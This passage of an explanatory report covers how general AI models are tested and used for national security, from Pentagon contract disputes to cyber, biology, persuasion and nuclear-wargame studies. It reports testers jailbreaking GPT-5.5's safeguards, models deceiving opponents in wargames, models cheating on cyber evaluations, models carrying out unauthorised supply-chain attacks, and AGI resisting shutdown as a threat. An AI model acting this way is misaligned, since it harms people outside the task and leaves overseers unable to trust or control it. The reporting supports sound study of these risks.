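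Developers enforce their policies partly by training models to decline certain requests, and they may also screen what users type with separate software. A model trained not to help plan violence can then refuse to summarise an intercepted message in which somebody else plans it, because the two requests look alike. Intelligence officers see this as a malfunction, but it is an unwanted side effect of a restriction that the developer has good reasons to keep.

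The Pentagon tried to reduce refusals through its contract with OpenAI. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a version of the contract, numbered P00003, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document shows that both parties agreed to the contents of a version numbered P00003 on 6 February 2026. OpenAI told The Intercept that the clause came from an earlier draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it.

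A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. There is good documentary evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but it does not establish that OpenAI promised to supply one.

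### Reading secrets and learning them

The Pentagon also wants models trained on classified material. When a classified report is given to a model as input, the text stays there for that session and doesn't change the model's weights. Training on the report does change the weights, so the model may later reveal some of the contents in an answer to someone who was never cleared to see them.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan that one defence official shared with MIT Technology Review. Companies such as OpenAI or xAI would bring a copy of a model to an accredited data centre and train it there on classified material, including surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials would first test the method on unclassified data such as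 commercial satellite images.

A military version of a public model might learn what a particular army's launchers look like and how its crews talk on the radio. A rival could then learn less about this version by studying the public one. The military weights would also be a new kind of secret, because a thief who copied them might get some of the intelligence along with the software.

Keeping secrets out of the training data does not remove the risk. At the event MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. If asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, it could do for the army's own forces what the launcher search did for an opponent's, and produce a list of weak points that no document contained.

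On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI software that helps decide what information should be classified, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If the trial goes well, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially appointed officials have always made. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use.

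The officials in charge face high error rates and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of CNAS told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling, but warned that it could also produce mistakes faster and that a rival might piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's case, the disagreement over refusals led to a lawsuit. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a special government policy, and that September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, drawing on Anthropic's court petition, reports that the company then dropped all but two of its restrictions, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

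Anthropic argued that today's frontier models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, since a model such as Claude might pick the wrong target. It also argued that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. The Pentagon replied that it could not rely on a model whose maker might stop it from doing a lawful job, such as selecting a target, in the middle of an operation.

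On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The formal notices followed on 4 March. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026) that by 20 March a Marine Corps colonel had confirmed that his service would not use Claude in Maven.

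Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. One of the laws concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no real basis for believing Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her order allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but not to extend a contract dispute into a campaign against the company's other business, as Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

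The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, considered the other law, which covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate how a system works. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

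The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, though other federal agencies may still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably take the case, because the circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

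OpenAI's position makes the Pentagon's case harder to understand. Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called rushed. OpenAI now states that its Pentagon contracts forbid using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As stated, these limits are at least as broad as the two Anthropic refused to drop. The difference may lie in the exact wording or in who decides whether a use breaks the rules, but outsiders would need the full contracts to tell.

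### Why a general model is harder to certify

Certifying a system means stating, after testing, that it is fit for a particular use. Testers need about 300 independent trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that a system errs less than 1% of the time. That number of trials is manageable for a launcher detector in one set of conditions.

If officers use a general model for 20 tasks in 10 kinds of conditions, the same standard requires 60,000 trials, even before anyone tests the tasks in combination. The developer may then release a new version, and strictly speaking the testers should start again. Officers will also find new tasks for the model. Nobody can list every task in advance, because armed forces buy a general model for its wide range of possible uses.

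Many of those tasks also have no known correct answers to test a model against. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) explain why this is true of statecraft. Governments bluff and hide their preferences, so testers may never learn what a rival intended. Testers also cannot observe what would have happened had a leader taken different advice. Success can mean several things, such as security and survival in office, and choosing between them is a political decision. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 papers and found only 12 that dealt directly with evaluating AI for foreign policy.

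Their remedy is to break the work into small tasks that testers can check, and have people combine the results. For the launcher search, an army would separately test how well the model translates intercepts and how often its database searches find the right deliveries. This would catch many errors, but it would lose some of the speed that made the general model attractive, and it would not show how an analyst behaves after reading forty convincing summaries in a row.

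A Pentagon memorandum of 9 March promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for Maven, Bloomberg reported. But Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, according to a Brennan Center report summarised by 3DTested (2026). His Barrier Removal Board can also waive testing rules. The Pentagon could test Maven more while testing less overall, but it now has fewer people to run those thousands of trials.

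### What dependence on developers changes

An army that owns an image-detection model, including its weights and training images, can keep using it after falling out with the contractor. The developer of a frontier model normally keeps the weights and decides when to update them, and only a few companies can build a replacement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed the risks of this arrangement for both sides. The Pentagon feared losing a tool during a war, and Anthropic found that it could lose far more than one contract by refusing.

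Armed forces can reduce their dependence on any single company by using several suppliers. GenAI.mil now offers three companies' models, and in his January memorandum Hegseth asked for systems whose components the department can replace as fast as companies release new ones. But frequent replacement makes certification harder, since each new component needs its own tests. Pozniak and Sania also warn that ministries and allies who rely on the same few models may all make the same mistake at once. If two allied staffs separately ask the same model whether a convoy is part of an exercise or an invasion, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

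Smaller states have less choice. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that Poland signed a five-year deal for Palantir's Maven Smart System on 27 November 2026, worth about $300 million. Poland's defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, and that no European company could offer the same abilities. Holding the servers protects Poland's data, but Palantir still writes the software, and nobody has published what Poland could do if the updates stopped.

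Armies can also hide less about a model when a private company supplies it. A rival can pay for the public version of ChatGPT or Gemini and test it for as long as it likes, which was never possible with Maven's detectors. The army can hide only how it uses the model and whatever training on classified data has added.

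## What tests show general models can do in security tasks

Both researchers and rivals can test public models, and in 2026 several groups published tests on work that matters to states. They measured how well general models attack computer networks, help untrained people in a biology laboratory and change people's minds. They also tested how the models behave when playing the leaders of nuclear powers. Outsiders can learn more about what the models can do from these tests than from the Pentagon's user counts, because the testers set the tasks and recorded the failures.

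### Attacking a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built two simulated computer networks for them to attack. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, also includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment.

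Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a small group, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

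| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. The failures on Cooling Tower are also weak evidence about models' ability to attack industrial systems, because the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary office computers before it reached those systems. GPT-5.5 did too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

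A small improvement in reliability can take a long attack from nearly impossible to fairly likely. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting through each of the 32 steps, and a single failure ends the attempt. It would finish about 3% of its attempts with a 90% chance at each step, about 27% with a 96% chance, and just over half with a 98% chance. In real attempts a model can often retry a step, but an observer who counts only completed attacks may still see none for years and then a sudden jump. AISI avoids this problem by also counting the steps a model completes.

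AISI's test networks are easier targets than most real ones because nobody defends them, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, but that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI also has a larger set of shorter tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons in the way METR does. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The newest figures are very uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and the latest models complete nearly all of them. AISI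 can calculate a time horizon for these models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on the simulated networks.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's results for GPT-5.5 suggested the gains were not confined to one family of models. Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was on sale to the public. OpenAI had trained it to refuse malicious requests, but AISI's testers took six hours, far less time than a hostile intelligence service would have, to find a way of phrasing requests that got round its safeguards every time. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, though The Decoder reports that AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

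### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments also worry that a general model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the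 filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this measure. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before they failed.

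This null result is weak evidence that models give no help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

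The models were least useful where beginners most needed to catch the models' mistakes. In a DNA assembly task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, which a beginner is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. Over the weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced.

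Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design.

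### Persuasion against experts

A state might use a general model to argue with foreign voters one at a time, which would take far too many people without AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing several frontier models with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AISI funded the work. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again.

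The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

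Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The models still led by 4.1 points. A model normally wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

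The models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the number of claims they can fit into a conversation. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were very bad at recognising false claims. This would help a propagandist, who doesn't need the claims to be true. But the human debaters couldn't paste in prepared text, so a well-organised team of campaigners might do better than they did.

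In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers asked people about the policy proposals again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a measurable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A foreign campaign would have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them, and it would first have to get their attention. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation about policy, which few people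 would do with a stranger online.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their choices.

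In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and much longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave them scores of up to 1,000, with concessions below zero, but the models saw only descriptions in words. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would turn it into something more extreme,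 and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Signals that matched its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | About three quarters |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | About three quarters |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | Half |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of those that involved tactical use or worse. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had picked. Some of Payne's footnotes contradict his main text by describing these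 two as GPT-5.2's own choice.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else did. In games without a deadline, its typical peak was 175 points on Payne's scale, roughly the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it was 900, above a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more of the same, and their predictions were badly wrong. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made the model less likely to escalate but didn't rule it out, though he can't inspect the training. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

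Payne reports that the models used deception without being told to. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, which included limited nuclear use, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. The models also used private information. In one case, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its opponent did not know an earlier escalation had been an accident, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate one.

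It is less clear that any opponent was deceived. Payne's appendix describes the signals in two incompatible ways. In the first, each side weighs the other's signal before seeing its action, while in the second, the signal becomes visible only on the following turn. If the second description is right, a signal could build or damage a reputation but could not mislead anyone about the move it accompanied. A model's written reasoning also may not show what produced its choice, a problem Payne discusses at length.

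The game's rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear use damaged both sides' forces, but a player could still win after using nuclear weapons, whereas a real leader would have to expect to lose cities. The game is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would advise a government to use nuclear weapons. The win rates are also rough because they come from only 21 games.

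The 2024 studies suggested that language models lean towards escalation, but Payne found that a single model can look timid or ruthless depending on whether the scenario has a time limit. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, and would have been wrong about crises with a deadline. Testers therefore need a wide range of scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

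### Whether the abilities improve together

Some models appear in more than one of these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through AISI's simulated company network on average, and it was also the most consistently persuasive model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Both tests also included GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4 played Payne's nuclear crises, and the beginners in the biology trial had access to models from the same series. Nobody could have used Heron's dogfighting program in any of these tests, but one general model can give a state several of these abilities at once.

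It is harder to show that the abilities improve together. The evidence of improvement is strong for cyber attacks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. However, developers work hard to make models good at programming, so this may not be entirely a side effect of general progress. Earlier research found that AI was no more persuasive than people on average, which suggests improvement, but the experiments differ too much to measure it. The biology trial covers a single summer, so it gives little evidence of change over time. Payne's game provides no scale for ranking models, because winning it is not the same as giving good advice.

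The null result in biology is the clearest exception to general improvement, and it has at least two possible explanations. The models of mid-2025 may not have been good enough; those in AISI's table came out at least several months later. Or models may help much less when a beginner has to carry out the work. On the simulated networks and in the persuasion experiments, the model did the work itself by writing text or code. In the laboratory, it could only advise someone who might spill the sample or fail to spot a bad suggestion.

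Repeating the trial with newer models would help decide between these explanations. If the main obstacle is the beginners' lack of manual skill, better models should make little difference. In that case, a state could expect a general model to help its hackers and propagandists well before it helped its laboratories and shipyards. But states employ trained scientists, who are much better able than a beginner to notice a wrong DNA sequence, and the trial did not test how much models help them.

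### From a test to an operation

Tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. AISI found that giving models more computing power during a test changes their scores and how fast the field appears to be progressing. A state with a large budget could spend far more on an important target than AISI spends on a test. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model reaches the answer through a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere.

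An operation also requires a model to leave everything except the target alone. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, whose strongest cyber abilities OpenAI restricts, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. In a real incident during a routine AISI cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. For a state, an unauthorised attack could be worse than a failed operation. If a model breaks into a neighbouring country's hospital network, that country will see an attack and have no way of knowing that nobody ordered it.

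Outsiders may never see the most informative tests. Only people given access by Anthropic could test Mythos Preview. AISI tested a newer version with the same name that did much better, so a rival that judged the model by the April results would have underestimated it within weeks. Published research can also leave out sensitive material. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations, partly because a full set, labelled with how much each one changed someone's mind, could be used to train a more persuasive model.

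Public evidence is scarcest for foreign policy advice. Of the 12 relevant papers that Pozniak and Sania found, only five tested models on real problems of statecraft, and the other seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy. The two acknowledge that governments or companies may be running classified tests, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A ministry that discovered its model gave reckless advice in a crisis would have good reason to keep that secret, since a rival could exploit the weakness.

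Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, which gives outsiders a delayed view of what closed models can do. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. Both figures are measured from a closed model's release, so they exclude any time its developer had already been using it privately.

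## What a more capable general system might give a state

A lead of four to seven months could be worth a great deal to a state or very little, depending on what a more capable system could do and how quickly the state could put it to use. The boldest forecasts concern AGI and superintelligence, which nobody can test yet, but readers can check the forecasts' reasoning and, in one case, the arithmetic.

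### Five problems and four advantages

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of problems that he and Joel Predd had drawn up at RAND, an American research organisation. They use AGI to mean human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

They think AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a program that could exploit flaws in an enemy's cyber defences and, in a single attack, leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. It might also shift the balance of power without any single weapon, by changing basic features of war such as how easily forces can hide. It might guide people without expertise through building a weapon of mass destruction. An AGI might escape human control, act against its makers' intentions and resist being switched off. The race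 to build it might also make the world less stable, because governments would act on what they believed a rival was about to achieve, whether or not they were right.

A state could gain from a new weapon or a shift in power, but the other three problems are dangers it would share with its rivals. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre also stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to build the decisive weapon before anyone can use one against it adds to the instability.

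Karl Mueller, also of RAND, looks more closely at the possible gains in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He lists four advantages that enthusiasts have claimed for AGI:

- military and cyber power that other states cannot defend themselves against
- defences that make a state invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack
- economic growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power
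- control of information good enough to "reprogram" a rival's politics.

Mueller catalogues these claims without endorsing them. His definition of AGI requires a system that can improve itself and create new applications without human help. He doesn't expect such a system before the 2030s, and thinks major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it.

The claim about information has weak support so far. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models' effect on opinion had mostly faded within months. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, expects AI propaganda to leave people more distrustful and divided. That would weaken a rival but not give anyone control over its politics.

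### Faster military research

AI could strengthen a state by speeding up its military research. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with missile submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Pruet and colleagues calculate that, in this scenario, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the last submarine's planned life before that submarine first deploys.

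The arithmetic is consistent. Ten years of research at ten times the usual pace is a century of ordinary progress, so by 2040 the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. A fifty-year gap then implies that the submarine retires in about 2080. If it first deploys shortly after 2040, it would serve for about 40 years, which is plausible.

The tenfold speed-up is much less certain, because sensor research includes work that AI may not accelerate much, such as building prototypes and testing them at sea. If AI makes a share *p* of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/10).

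| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed-up | Ordinary progress from 2030 to 2040 | Level reached by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 times | 100 years | That expected in 2130 |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53 years | That expected in 2083 |
| Half | 1.8 times | 18 years | That expected in 2048 |

If a tenth of the work stays slow, the fifty-year gap almost disappears, and the science only reaches the level expected around the time the submarine retires. That would still be very bad for a navy that had planned on decades of safety. If half the work stays slow, the navy has the more familiar problem of facing the sensors of 2048 eight years early.

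A state would also have to turn scientific progress into equipment, manufacturing sensors and spreading them over an ocean, before it could threaten submarines. The same faster research might produce quieter hulls or better decoys. Fearon passes on a simpler suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy hunters cannot follow.

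Experts disagree widely about how much AI will accelerate science. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, warn that AI could instead slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. Models have shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such superconductors would make it more practical to detect the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull.

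### Labour, planning and intelligence

Mitre asks what the US government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each in the top 1% of their profession. A government with such a model could search for flaws in all the software a rival uses, and repair flaws in its own country's software.

A workforce like this needs chips to run on, and Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million dedicated to AI. If each of Mitre's programmers kept one chip busy, a million of them would occupy up to a fifth of the total. A country with a tenth as many chips could run only about half a million programmers, even if it gave up every other use of AI. Pruet and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain, and how long it would take to turn its computers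 over to national purposes in an emergency. A country with many scattered data centres may take longer to do this than one with fewer computers but closer ties between its companies and its army.

Forecasts of explosive economic growth also assume cheap expert labour. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI, a research group, in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Epoch found in 2024 that training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a run of this size would be five or six years away, though nobody knows whether it would be enough for AGI.

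Better planning could produce more sudden advantages. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that seem attractive unless a planner looks far enough ahead. For instance, an army might move its fuel to a forward port. This works well for seven steps, but at the eighth the enemy cuts the only railway and strands the fuel. A planner that looks six steps ahead will choose the move, and so will one that looks seven ahead, but one that looks eight ahead will avoid it. Extra computing power may therefore make no difference for a while, then suddenly allow one side to set traps that the other cannot see.

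AI might also improve intelligence by working out secrets that nobody has leaked. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as a cabinet's discussion of war plans, from secrets about the physical world, such as an algorithm. A model might use cabinet members' past behaviour to estimate what they said. It might also rediscover a secret algorithm independently. The British agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, a method that lets strangers exchange coded messages, and kept it secret for years before outsiders discovered it independently and published it.

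Some secrets leave no evidence from which they could be inferred. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in a private room. Until he gives the order, no amount of intelligence will reveal which he chose.

### Why nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent

Fearon accepts that AI may change a great deal, but he doubts that it would let one nuclear power conquer another. He uses "AGI" broadly, for anything from existing models to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary claims about all of them. He also complains that sensible policy discussion is impossible if one side of the debate can assume AI has any capability that the laws of physics allow.

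Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. This limits the value of explosive growth, since a state that had doubled its economy still could not safely invade North Korea.

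To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would require finding submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at the same time and getting thousands of steps right. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. At 99.9%, there is still an 18% chance that at least one survives. The attacker also cannot learn whether its real chance is 99% or 99.9%, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under realistic conditions. The defender can also add decoys, which are much cheaper than missiles.

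A perfect defence faces similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

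The calculation for the 200 weapons assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. The best reply to Fearon is that a cyberattack might break this assumption, because one flaw in the system that carries launch orders could disable every weapon at once. Mitre's million programmers would be well suited to finding such a flaw. Fearon answers that states already keep these systems largely disconnected from outside networks, could isolate them further, and can protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes. A disabled command system would also eventually recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before it did. His answer is persuasive for a state that prepares carefully, but outsiders cannot check how carefully each nuclear power has prepared.

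Fearon's argument also depends on countermeasures arriving in time. He concedes that this varies with political and organisational circumstances, and that rushing to restore a threatened deterrent would bring its own dangers. If research sped up tenfold, a state might need new submarines long before it could build them. He replies that few leaders would risk their cities for a brief and untested advantage, which is probably true outside a severe crisis.

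His argument doesn't cover every conflict, because most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers also fight over things they would not risk their cities for. Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If only one side could find every hidden flaw in military networks, it might also gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. He is more worried about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens than about conquest. The null result in the biology trial offers only limited reassurance about the risk from such pathogens.

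Governments might also act on mistaken beliefs about AGI. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than what AGI can do, so a leader who wrongly expected to lose the power to retaliate might consider a preventive attack. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller blame the dangers of an all-out race on the expectation that the winner's advantage would be overwhelming and lasting.

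### Adaptation on the battlefield

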